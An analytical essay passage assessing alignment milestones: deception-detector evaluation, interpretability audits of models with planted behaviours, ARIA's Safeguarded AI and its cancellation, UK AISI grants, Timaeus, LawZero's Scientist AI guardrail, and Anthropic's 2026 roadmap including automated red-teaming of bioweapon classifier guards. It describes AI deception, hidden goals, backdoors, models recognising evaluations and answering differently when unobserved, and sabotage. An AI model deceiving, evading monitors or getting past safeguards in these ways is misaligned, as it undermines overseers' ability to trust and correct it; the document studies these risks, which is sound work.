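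Some commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson. One argued that open-ended curiosity drives the most important discoveries, that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking them for results within ten years would have made their work worse. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental steps. A long-standing critic of interpretability thought the field's disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable.

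The point about Newton is a fair warning against making every project pass a practical test. But for each curious researcher who makes a great discovery, many others spend years on ideas that lead nowhere, and outsiders can hardly tell them apart until late. DeepMind's time limit is a reasonable compromise if some researchers elsewhere keep working without one.

### Testing a lie detector without known lies

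A proxy task can mislead if researchers cannot be sure of the right answers. DeepMind's team gave the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it admits in writing that it is about to lie. The detector would score very well on many tests but miss a model that deceives carefully.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argued that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to test a detector, which are cases they can confidently label as honest or as strategic deception. Strategic deception means a systematic attempt to give somebody a false belief in order to achieve something. The paper identified three obstacles.

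A false signal need not be strategic. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door may be tricking its owner, or may just have learned that whining leads to playtime in the garden. A poker player bluffs based on what they think the opponent believes. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

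Models also play roles. In one widely used test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that everything was secure, but it seemed to be writing fiction, because it surrounded its answer with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in this test, it very often named an AI researcher.

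A prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, hoping to make it lie about its identity. Gemini claimed to be Qwen so persistently that they concluded it probably believed this, in which case it was being honest.

They then considered five ways around these obstacles:

- Researchers could detect any statement that a model knows to be false, whatever its motive. This makes examples easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.
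- They could label a model as deceptive when its written reasoning states an intention to deceive. This is sound for current models, but a detector tested this way may recognise only deception that models put into words.
- They could train model organisms to deceive. The same doubts about belief and motive apply to these models.
- They could collect cases from real use. These avoid some of the artificiality, but researchers still have to work out why the model did it.
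- They could test detectors on simple lies and hope the results carry over to strategic ones. This has often worked in machine learning, but confirming it here requires examples of strategic deception.

Smith and colleagues considered all five valuable but none sufficient. Their dog example suggests a partial remedy. If the dog stops whining once its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably responding to what the owner believes. Researchers could similarly change what a model thinks its listener knows, and count a falsehood as strategic only if the model adapts. Each example would take a lot of work, but a detector tested on fifty such cases would deserve more trust than one tested on thousands of doubtful ones.

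This difficulty limits what any test of the 2027 goal can show. In the illustrative version above, the outside laboratory knows which models it trained to deceive, but it cannot be certain that their deception resembles deception that arises on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledged that their models may be easier to audit than a naturally misaligned one, because planting a behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model.

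### The goal in December 2026

Anthropic has less than a month left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and almost thirteen months if it means by the end of the year.

The answer also depends on how strictly people read the goal. Interpretability can already detect some problems in real models, as the work on Sonnet 4.5 showed. But the *AuditBench* results fall far short of the stricter illustrative reading, which would require auditors to find a problem in three models out of four. Interpretability tools averaged less than 50% even on the easiest group, with ten guesses allowed. The auditors would also have to beat auditors without access to the internals, but the best tools in *AuditBench* needed no such access. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results do not measure false alarms.

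Those results probably understate what Anthropic can do. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and it worked without human help, which made a large difference in the saboteur test when it was available. A team of experts with a current model might do much better. They could check by rerunning the benchmark, since Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and code. Anthropic has also released an open replication of the model from its 2025 study.

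Anthropic's 2026 roadmap also includes interpretability in its alignment goal. Amodei's original sentence still has no agreed test, so at the end of 2027 Anthropic could truthfully say that interpretability detects most of the problems the company knows about, even if nobody knows how many others it misses.

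## Publicly funded and nonprofit programmes, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic set its own interpretability goal and can decide for itself whether it has succeeded. A grant-funded team has less freedom because its funder may ask what the grant achieved. This makes grant-funded plans somewhat more checkable.

The clearest example is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research.

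### A proof instead of a test

The programme's first director set out the original plan. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, began with a weakness of ordinary safety tests, which is that testers can only try a finite set of questions. If they find a problem, the model has a problem. If they find none, users may still cause one by prompting the model in ways nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every plausible starting condition, even if there are infinitely many. Write I for that family of conditions and p for the largest acceptable risk. The guarantee is then

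P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p for every condition C in I

Three components together would produce it:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. It has to handle both risks with known probabilities and uncertainties that nobody can put a probability on.
- A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

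Suppose an AI controls part of an electricity grid. The world model would describe how demand, storage and power stations respond to the AI's commands. The specification might limit the yearly chance of a blackout that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. Another AI could search for the proof, and nobody would have to trust that second AI, because a small, well-understood program can check a proof even if it was very hard to find.

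The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the model omits that a heatwave raises demand and weakens power lines at the same time, the grid can still fail even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, which is easier than auditing a neural network but still not easy.

He organised the programme around three claims that sceptics make, and proposed a demonstration to refute each:

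| Sceptics' claim | Demonstration |
|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool that experts in power grids or epidemics can use to write models and specifications without being mathematicians |
| A provably safe AI system would not be competitive | A controller, tested in simulation, that has proven safety bounds and beats uncertified controllers on both performance and resilience |
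| Nobody would use such a system | An organisation that runs one in production |

All three are outcome goals, and the controller goal includes the comparison that many alignment milestones lack. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple also aimed to beat existing operations in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

In his theory of change, he estimated that people expected this route to safe AI to take 30 years and to deliver about 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way. A successful programme would shift those expectations to 13 years and 6%, which in his simplified model would make it rational for rival developers to cooperate on the safer route. Surveys of experts before and after the programme could show whether opinion had moved that far.

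### What became of ARIA's milestones

ARIA planned to spend £18 million on the machine learning part of the programme and used a stage gate, a point at which a funder reviews the results of one phase and decides whether to pay for the next. ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to develop full proposals. One nonprofit organisation would then receive the £18 million, and teams that had missed the earlier round could also apply.

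ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for that larger award, asked applicants better questions than most companies ask themselves. Applicants had to propose a quantitative metric for each of four technical objectives, measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools, and predict how each metric would change over two years, given both their own work and general progress in AI.

That last request matters a lot. Suppose existing tools can prove 20% of a set of safety properties, a team promises 70% by the end of 2027, and ordinary AI models would reach 60% by then anyway. The funder would be paying £18 million for a gain of 10 percentage points, rather than the apparent 50.

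ARIA reached the same kind of conclusion about the whole award. Applications closed on October 1, 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 28, 2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now expected many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop to arrive "by default". When he told colleagues that he would probably select no team, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and they did.

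The same call had listed dated milestones for the rest of the programme, and the cancellation affected most of them.

| Due | Milestone set in June 2025 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine learning team signs off the requirements for the programme's software | ARIA cancelled the award, so the team that was supposed to sign never existed |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to two to four areas and builds full products | ARIA dropped the planned funding call and turned to cybersecurity |
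| September 2026 | Theorists hand over a complete definition of the language for models, specifications and proofs | Unclear from ARIA's public pages |
| August or September 2027 | Developers finish the software, and the machine learning organisation takes over its maintenance | Not yet due, but ARIA needs a different maintainer |
| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver usable products or real pilots | ARIA now focuses on security software, due by the end of November 2027 |

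The language definition is the easiest of the five items to check, since anyone can look for a document. In late September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described it as an "intended output", a single text about as long as a dissertation. Websites are often out of date, so this is only weak evidence that the theorists were late.

ARIA gave separate reasons for dropping the power grids and clinical trials. It had hoped to show a way of deploying powerful AI that would be much less risky than a general-purpose chatbot. According to the programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Safer deployment protects people less if anyone can get such a model. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, added in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that international agreement to deploy powerful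 AI only behind mathematical safeguards had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

ARIA publicly said that one of its hypotheses was false, which few organisations do, and it also moved the money. But it had never said how fast AI would have to progress before the £18 million award stopped making sense. Dalrymple compared events with his own expectations, which outsiders could not look up. The new thesis also has a vaguer standard for success. The 2024 goal was to beat existing operations in a domain worth billions of pounds, whereas Ammann defines narrow success as "credible proof points" on consequential systems and the tools that make them possible.

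### Eight weeks to build, prove and attack

The replacement has a much shorter feedback loop. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, pays "blue teams" to build security software and prove that it has certain properties, with AI doing much of the work. They work in eight-week sprints:

1. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves its properties against a stated specification and threat model.
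2. For one week, an independent red team tries to break it, having watched the work from the start. It reports every attack and supplies the evidence needed to reproduce any that succeeded.
3. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

The first sprint was due to start on September 1, 2026. On that schedule, an interim milestone comes after three sprints, around mid-February 2027, and the programme ends in November. By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

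Measured against the five questions, this is among the better designs in any roadmap, because it has something to observe, a date, a judge with no stake in the software, and a decision to make afterwards. Blue teams must also publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can check whether a team proved anything useful. This matters because a proof rules out only bugs that violate the specification, and the specification may miss the attack that matters.

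The pass mark is weak because ARIA lists nine qualities it will look for, such as a realistic threat model and good performance against the red team, without saying how well a team must do on them. It could have based a threshold on a figure in its own call. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years, or 344 lines per person-year. At that rate, three people would verify about 120 lines in a six-week sprint. A team that verified 3,000 lines of similar difficulty in that time would be 25 times faster, and ARIA could reasonably count that as a pass for the claim that AI makes formal proof practical.

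One week is also a short time for a red team to attack production software, even after six weeks of observation. ARIA could test how reliable a clean report is by planting a few known flaws in a copy of each system.

Even a complete success would provide little evidence about alignment. A verified firewall works equally well whether the AI that wrote it was loyal or scheming, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. This makes the firewall worth building, but it also means that the firewall can't be used to test the AI's intentions. Ammann accepts that the amount of useful work people can get from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. One of the open questions she lists for the programme is whether it can assume that frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

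### The Alignment Project's open questions

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose researchers outlined the safety case based on debate, funds alignment research more directly through the Alignment Project. The UK government launched the project on July 30, 2025, with more than £15 million. By February 2026, funding had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for about 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and ARIA also back the project, and most of the research happens outside the companies. First-round grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

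UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two aims for the research the fund will support. One is to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try, and the other is to design systems that don't try. The research areas under these aims range from AI control, which deals with restricting and monitoring models, to learning theory. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute acknowledged that many of its questions concern scalable oversight and debate, and said it wanted to bring other areas up to similar levels of detail.

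The learning theory area shows how the institute writes a problem. Each topic has a summary, an explanation of why it matters, a list of established subproblems and a list of questions on which the institute knew of no earlier work. The questions in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* have no dates, but some are quite close to being testable:

- How quickly do models forget safety constraints when developers keep fine-tuning them, and can theory put an upper limit on the rate? A researcher could publish a limit and see whether new training runs break it.
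- Is there a measurable statistic that reveals when a model is hiding a goal that differs from its training objective? If so, at what scale does it spike, and can researchers forecast the spike? This would be a risky prediction in Popper's sense if somebody made it before training the larger model.
- Can training that targets a model's internal activity remove hidden triggers for bad behaviour with "a high success rate"? Somebody still has to choose the rate.

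These questions are more precise than MIRI's 2014 request for a "satisfactory" set of priors, as the subject has since moved closer to experiment. They are still questions, though, so a public agenda made up of them does not commit to any result that it could fail to reach.

In these programmes, the milestones are in the grants. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), researchers normally receive their money monthly in arrears, and only after they submit "milestone-based reporting". A missed milestone could therefore affect a team's funding within weeks, a firmer consequence than any company has attached to its alignment research. Researchers cannot promise a theorem every month, so frequent payments favour goals such as running an experiment or drafting a paper. A funder that wants outcomes also has to ask for a few larger tests.

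The agenda does not show what each grantee promised. When each grant ends, UK AISI could publish the project's milestones and say which ones the team met, leaving out anything sensitive. With sixty projects, this would be an unusually good record of how often alignment research goes to plan.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* introduced the first grantees in February 2026, so it would be unfair to expect much from them yet. The most checkable public promise was about the fund itself. In March 2026 the institute still expected to reopen applications that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

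### Timaeus and the shape of learning

Some of the institute's questions come from singular learning theory, the field the nonprofit Timaeus works in. Timaeus wants to understand how a model's abilities and values form during training, so that developers can notice problems early instead of auditing the finished model. Like ARC, it hopes to learn things from theory that a model's behaviour does not reveal.

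Its central measurement is the local learning coefficient, written λ. Start from a trained network and consider small changes to its internal numbers. Some changes make the network's error (its loss) noticeably worse, and others make almost no difference. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε worse. For small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

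For example, in a network with one adjustable number w and a loss of w², the range of w that meets the tolerance ε shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the loss curve is flatter at the bottom and λ is 1/4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the acceptable range 100 times in the first case but only 10 times in the second. A low λ means that many settings keep the loss within the tolerance, and the theory treats such a solution as simpler.

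The theory makes a prediction about which solution an ideal Bayesian learner will prefer after n examples. It compares, approximately,

n × loss + λ × log n

and favours the solution with the lower total. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a sophisticated one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 40. With few examples the crude solution wins because it is simpler. At about 31,000 examples the sophisticated one overtakes it, and the learner switches. Learning should therefore happen in stages, with fairly sudden changes between them.

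Real networks learn by gradient descent, so the prediction may not apply to them. Timaeus researchers and their collaborators have looked for such stages in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. In a two-layer language model, changes in the estimated λ coincided with changes in what the model had learned. It first learned common pairs of words, then longer phrases, then how to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text.

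This result is encouraging, and it could have been negative. But matching stages to a curve after training is much easier than forecasting them, and learning word pairs is very different from learning to deceive. The step that matters for alignment is predicting a sudden change in a model's capabilities or honesty from λ measured during training. UK AISI's agenda treats whether this can be done as an open question.

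That question is the most checkable item in this line of research, and it can be tested without setting a calendar date. Before a training run that another team has designed to produce dishonesty, researchers could publish a forecast of when the dishonesty will emerge. They would pass if their forecast was more accurate than one based only on the ordinary loss curve.

### A predictor without goals

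LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, is trying to build an AI without goals, which would avoid the problem of giving it good ones. Its proposed Scientist AI would have one part that generates theories to explain what it observes and another that uses them to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty. The system would predict what happens in the world but not try to change it.

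Scientist AI would be used early on as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and developers would block any action whose estimated chance is above a set limit. This resembles ARIA's gatekeeper, but uses an estimate instead of a proof. Later, Scientist AI could help scientists with their research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely.

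To be useful, the guardrail must seldom block harmless actions, which is difficult when harmful actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the guardrail catches 99% of harmful actions but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block about 100 harmless actions for every harmful one it catches. Users will soon want to switch it off. A milestone for the guardrail should set a very low limit on false alarms and require better results than an ordinary language model gets on the same question.

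The estimates also have to be calibrated, which means that about 10% of the actions the system rates as 10% likely to cause harm do cause harm. Researchers can measure this for common, minor harms but not for catastrophes, because there are no examples to count. The guardrail's most important estimates therefore have the least direct evidence behind them.

Safety requires a different test because a predictor can influence the world through its answers. If it predicts a bank run and people believe it, the prediction may cause one. A system that had learned to favour such answers would be pursuing a goal, whatever its designers called it. To test for this, researchers could ask the same questions when people will act on the answers and when nobody will see them, and check that the probabilities stay the same. A model that distinguishes the two situations could still cheat, so the test would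 be more convincing alongside evidence from the model's internals.

A system that contains a safe predictor is not necessarily safe. A system that repeatedly asks the predictor which action would best achieve some aim, and carries out each answer, is an agent. A developer would therefore have to test the predictor in the set-up people actually use.

The natural time to require all of this is when a developer wants to let agents act without a person approving each step. Passing the test on small models before then would be useful evidence, particularly if outsiders chose the actions and knew which were harmful.

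### What a funder's gate can and cannot do

A company that misses its own goal usually decides what happens next, as OpenAI did with its pledge of computing power. Under a stage gate, the researchers and the person judging them are at least in different organisations, and further funding depends on the judgement. ARIA's procurement notice describes a modest example, a plan to advance an estimated two to four application teams to a second, better-funded phase. Each team knew that most of the money would come in the second phase and that it might not be selected.

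Making funding depend on milestones doesn't remove the incentive to choose easy ones. It may strengthen that incentive, because researchers often propose their own milestones and can lose their funding if they miss one. ARIA guarded against this well by requiring baselines and forecasts, since a team had to say in its application if AI progress would anyway deliver what it was promising.

ARIA never found out how well this would work because it closed the £18 million competition before choosing a winner, for a reason unrelated to the quality of the teams' plans. Closing it was probably a sensible use of public money, but it meant that the most carefully specified set of alignment metrics in any of these programmes produced no result.

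The episode shows that grantees answer to the funder, but the funder, much like a company, sets and judges its own goals. ARIA chose the programme's aims, revised them when AI advanced faster than expected, and will decide whether the 2027 proof points are credible. It has been more open about its reasons than most companies. It could make its judgment easier to check before the interim milestone in February by publishing the red team's reports once the blue teams have fixed the flaws, and by stating now how many successful attacks would count against the idea that AI has made formal proof practical.

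## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready, and began publishing safety goals with deadlines and reporting how it did on them. No funder can withhold money if Anthropic misses a goal. Still, few AI companies have published anything closer to a set of checkable milestones, and most of the first deadlines have passed.

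### Goals meant to get work done

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic (2026) gives two reasons for making it public. The first is that many of the goals need work from departments with different managers and priorities, and a public date can act as a "forcing function" that gets people to do work they might otherwise put off. Anthropic thinks its Responsible Scaling Policy had this effect on ASL-3, the protections it built for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The second reason is that Anthropic hopes other developers will borrow the goals or publish their own.

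The policy requires Anthropic to keep a roadmap and report on it, but not to meet any particular goal. Anthropic says it will "openly grade" its progress on these public goals. It can change them at any time, though it says it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. The roadmap sets no penalty for falling short, although according to GovAI, Anthropic says that doing so would "reflect poorly" on the company.

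The public version of the roadmap is also incomplete, because Anthropic removes details that might reveal valuable techniques or help attackers. The company gives the full text to all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's staff can therefore compare the published grades with the original wording, but the public can check the promises only in part.

The roadmap's most useful feature for outsiders is its archive, *Previous goals* (2026), which keeps the old text of each goal that Anthropic has finished, dropped or significantly changed, often with a statement of how confident the company was. Readers can therefore see when Anthropic has made a goal easier, which is hard to do with most company plans.

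### Twelve goals and their results

Anthropic had set twelve goals by late November, counting two follow-up security projects separately.

| Goal | Area | Due | Type | What Anthropic had to do | Result by November 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" projects | Security | April 1, 2026 | Output | Begin one to three projects, with further goals and timelines | Met, with two projects |
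| Principles for data retention | Safeguards | April 1, 2026 | Output | Write an internal report, then set a new goal or announce that there would be none | Report finished March 29; no new goal |
| Roadmap for policymakers | Policy | July 1, 2026 | Output | Publish ambitious policy proposals | Declared met on July 8 |
| Mock secure research environment, phase 1 | Security | May 15, 2026, moved to September 30 | Output | List the components needed and estimate costs and timelines | "Broadly achieved" |
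| Provable inference | Security | September 30, 2026 | Output | Build a prototype | Met |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | Alignment | October 1, 2026 | Mostly process | Check training data, audit models and test the audits | Retired on October 19 |
| World-class internal red-teaming | Safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Outcome | Match or beat all bug bounty participants together | Met on October 6 |
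| Proposal on embedded evaluators | Policy | December 15, 2026 | Output | Publish a proposal covering funding, access and independence | Pending |
| Fully automated attack investigations | Safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Outcome | Investigate misuse effectively with "minimal or no human involvement" | Pending |
| "Eyes on everything" | Several | January 1, 2027 | Process | Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them | Pending |
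| Framework for the pace of AI development | Policy | January 15, 2027 | Output | Publish a proposal, or explain why not | Pending |
| Leveling up across the board | Security | July 1, 2027 | Output | Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | Pending; widened in October |

The goals due in April were easy. Anthropic said it was "highly confident" that it would choose some security projects and finish a report on data retention, which concerns how long it keeps customers' conversations. In the summary of the retention goal, Anthropic said it would use the report to set new goals, but the details also allowed it to announce that it wouldn't set one. It did so in May, saying that it was already undertaking a major project on retention and that other internal processes would keep the work moving.

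The goal on the pace of AI development gives Anthropic a similar choice, so Anthropic can fail it only by publishing nothing by January 15. This is a reasonable way to commit to thinking about an open question, but meeting the goal will show little more than that Anthropic published something on time.

The moonshot projects were more demanding. One was to build a small imitation of Anthropic's research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks, to find out how much this would slow people's work. On May 5, ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30 so that the same people could work on its broader security goal. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and tested real workloads in them, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments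 "in the near future". The work seems to have made Anthropic more optimistic about at least part of the idea, but the company had done little on physical security, which the project was also supposed to simulate.

Anthropic announced the delay before the deadline, which is better than explaining it afterwards, and its reason was plausible. An outsider still cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the May date if it had not moved the staff. For some weeks Anthropic also mistakenly displayed the new deadline as September 15, a small error that was possible only because the deadline was a specific date. It corrected the error in July.

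The other project, provable inference, signs a model's outputs so that a checker can confirm which weights (the model's internal numbers) produced them. If an attacker secretly altered a model after training, the signatures should no longer match. Anthropic's prototype works on its production systems, and a related system for signing internal traffic has caught one harmless fault. Provable inference could become an important defence against sabotage, but it would not detect a misaligned model that nobody had tampered with. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a post on the technique.

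Anthropic met the July policy goal with its Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises what appears to be the same framework, which would require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. Readers can check that the proposals exist, but whether they are "ambitious" is a matter of opinion.

The next policy goal, due on December 15, is a proposal for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders placed inside AI companies. The proposal has to explain who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and how they would stay independent. Amodei's outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes embedded evaluators and also covers the pace of AI development, so Anthropic might count it towards both pending policy goals. The December requirements are specific enough to prevent too generous a reading of that goal.

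### Beating the bounty hunters

The red-teaming goal shows that Anthropic can set a measurable target. The red teaming tested classifier guards, which are AI models that screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find ways past these guards.

In February, Anthropic set out to build an internal method at least as good at this as all the bounty participants together. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 1, 2027, since progress on this research problem might be hard to predict. Anthropic would judge success by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

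Anthropic compared its automated system with the human participants in bounties it ran between April 20 and September 11. Both worked on the same eight questions against the same three generations of guards, for a total of 24 question-guard pairs. The system matched the best human submission on one pair and beat it on the other 23. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

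Luck is a poor explanation for this result. If the two sides were equally good and the pairs were independent, the system would have about a one in eight million chance of winning all 23 untied pairs. The pairs are not independent, because each question appears three times. But even if each question counts only once, the chance of coming out ahead on all eight is one in 256.

The result doesn't quite match the February wording. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison used only guards against biological ones. Beating the best human attempt on each question also doesn't show that the system found everything that hundreds of people found. The bounty participants might have discovered ten different weaknesses while the system exploited one very effectively. Anthropic judged the system's findings more substantial overall and said it would publish a longer account later.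 That account should explain how Anthropic scored the submissions and how varied the system's successes were.

Readers can make these complaints about details because the goal was specific. It was already clear in February that the goal would fail if people found more than the machine did. OpenAI also set and graded its own goal, an automated research intern, but nobody could have said what would count as failing to meet it.

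The red-teaming result shows only that Anthropic now has a faster way to find weaknesses in its safeguards. It doesn't show how many weaknesses remain or how quickly Anthropic fixes them. It also concerns people misusing a model, and a model could be badly misaligned even if its safeguards against biological weapons were flawless.

### The alignment goal, part by part

The roadmap's only goal devoted to alignment, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", had several parts and was due on October 1. In the Constitution, a public document, Anthropic explains what kind of entity it wants Claude to be and which principles Claude should follow.

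| Part | What Anthropic promised | What it reported on October 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Keep the published Constitution in step with the one used in training | Done, and will continue |
| Training data | Check a representative sample of data and rewards for egregious conflicts with the Constitution | Tried it, found nothing new, stopped doing it routinely |
| Alignment assessments | Examine Claude's behaviour and publish the findings | Done for "all assessed models" |
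| Interpretability | Use it to learn something that behavioural tests alone would miss | Evidence from it appears in all recent system cards, the reports published with new models |
| Tests of the alignment arguments | Attack them thoroughly, probably using deliberately misaligned models | Done and published, but less extensively than intended |

The first part is the easiest to check, though Anthropic loosened it in July. Anthropic had promised to update the public text within 90 days of a relevant internal change. The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the changed text, inside or outside the company. If Anthropic rewrote the Constitution on January 1 and deployed the first model trained on it on May 1, the old deadline would be April 1 and the new one July 30. Outsiders may therefore learn of the change four months later than under the old rule. Anthropic called the new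 rule a clarification, and it makes some sense, since an unused draft affects nobody.

The report on alignment assessments refers to "all assessed models", which leaves out any model that Anthropic didn't assess. The original goal was more demanding because it required an audit before the public release of any model significantly more capable than those in the previous Risk Report, and within a "reasonable period" for internal models that posed notable new risks. A list of models with their deployment and audit dates would have let readers check whether Anthropic met this goal.

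The most interesting standard was for interpretability, which Anthropic wanted to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The October update says that interpretability has become an important part of the assessments, but not whether it found anything that the other methods had missed. Comparing auditors with and without interpretability tools would answer that question and provide useful evidence on Amodei's 2027 goal.

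The admitted shortfall was in testing the alignment arguments, which means checking whether Anthropic's reasons for trusting its models would also have led it to trust a bad one. These tests support part of Anthropic's case for its current models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". One of its four supporting claims draws on experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models. On that evidence alone, the report calls such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" in the models it covers. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. More extensive tests might have strengthened the case or exposed a weakness in it.

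Anthropic had stated "high confidence" in the parts of the assessment work that did not involve interpretability and moderate confidence in the parts that did. But it says it fell short on the tests with misaligned models, which belonged at least partly to the high-confidence group. In the same paragraph it had warned that its earlier exercises were too limited to count as thorough. It never said how many more exercises would be enough, so readers can't tell how far short it fell.

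### A check that found nothing

The training data check deserves a closer look, because stopping a safety check after it finds nothing can be either sensible or reckless.

Anthropic planned to have Claude check a sample of the material used in the later stages of training, including the rewards, for serious conflicts with the Constitution, such as a reward that favoured flattering users over telling them the truth. The check found nothing that Anthropic's existing reviews missed. A recent repeat "again flagged nothing", and Anthropic no longer runs the check routinely.

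If the check works, finding only problems that existing reviews already catch is a good reason to stop using it, because staff could spend the time on something else. For example, if existing reviews caught 40 bad items in a sample and the new check, working independently, caught 20 of the same items and no others, the existing reviews would probably be catching nearly everything the new check could detect. If the new check caught nothing, the data might be clean, the sample might be too small to contain rare problems, or the check might not work.

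The October update doesn't make clear which of these cases is closer to what happened. It doesn't give the sample size or say whether anyone tried the check on known problems. Adding 50 deliberately bad items to the sample would be a simple way to find out. If Claude flagged 48 of them, an otherwise empty report would be a good sign about the data. If it flagged five, Anthropic would have retired the check for finding nothing when the check itself didn't work.

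Another problem with using Claude as the inspector is that it might share the blind spot that makes an item harmful, and the goal covered only conflicts "in ways that Claude itself can detect". Some of the planted items should therefore be of kinds that earlier versions of Claude missed.

### Honest learning or a missing pass mark?

Anthropic says it retired the goal because it wants more time to consider which goals are "most effective for alignment". It promises to publish more of its thinking and, in the meantime, to keep the public Constitution up to date. As of November 24, it had set no new alignment goal. Alignment was then the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal of its own, although the "eyes on everything" project includes watching for concerning behaviour by AI systems.

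There are good reasons to read this as honest learning. Anthropic volunteered that it had tested its arguments less than it meant to, which outsiders would have struggled to prove, and reported that a check it had designed turned out to be redundant. A company concerned only with its image could have declared the goal met, since the goal was loosely worded and most of the work had been done in some form. Continuing a useless procedure because it appears on a public list would also waste researchers' time.

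However, the goal had no pass mark. Anthropic promised to grade its goals openly, but it labelled this one "retired" instead of grading it. By its own account, it completed some parts, fell short on one and abandoned another, but the goal included no rule for combining these results into a grade. Anthropic also never defined "thoroughly" or "meaningful signal". And since it had written in February that its practices were "already fairly similar" to the goal, completing it would have been weak evidence of progress.

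The goal did include a long-term aim that could be developed into a better goal. Anthropic wanted released versions of Claude to egregiously violate the Constitution only rarely, or only when users deliberately broke the models' safeguards. This aim describes an outcome, and Anthropic could replace "rarely" with a number. If reviewers examined three million randomly chosen conversations and found no such violation, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million, provided they would have recognised a violation when they saw one.

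Even this would leave gaps, because the aim covers only real-world use of released models and violations that Claude can detect. On October 9, ten days before it retired the goal, Anthropic published a report, listed on its *Alignment* research page, on unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use. Such actions might not count under the long-term aim, even though internal systems have some of the best opportunities for sabotage.

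Anthropic could also use the format that worked for red-teaming. An outside team could train twenty models, some of them misaligned, and give them to Anthropic's automated assessment and expert human auditors. The assessment would pass if it found at least as many of the flaws as the best auditor, with no more false alarms. This would be harder to arrange than the bounty comparison because someone has to plant the flaws first. But Anthropic already trains such models, so the obstacle is probably choosing a standard more than finding a method.

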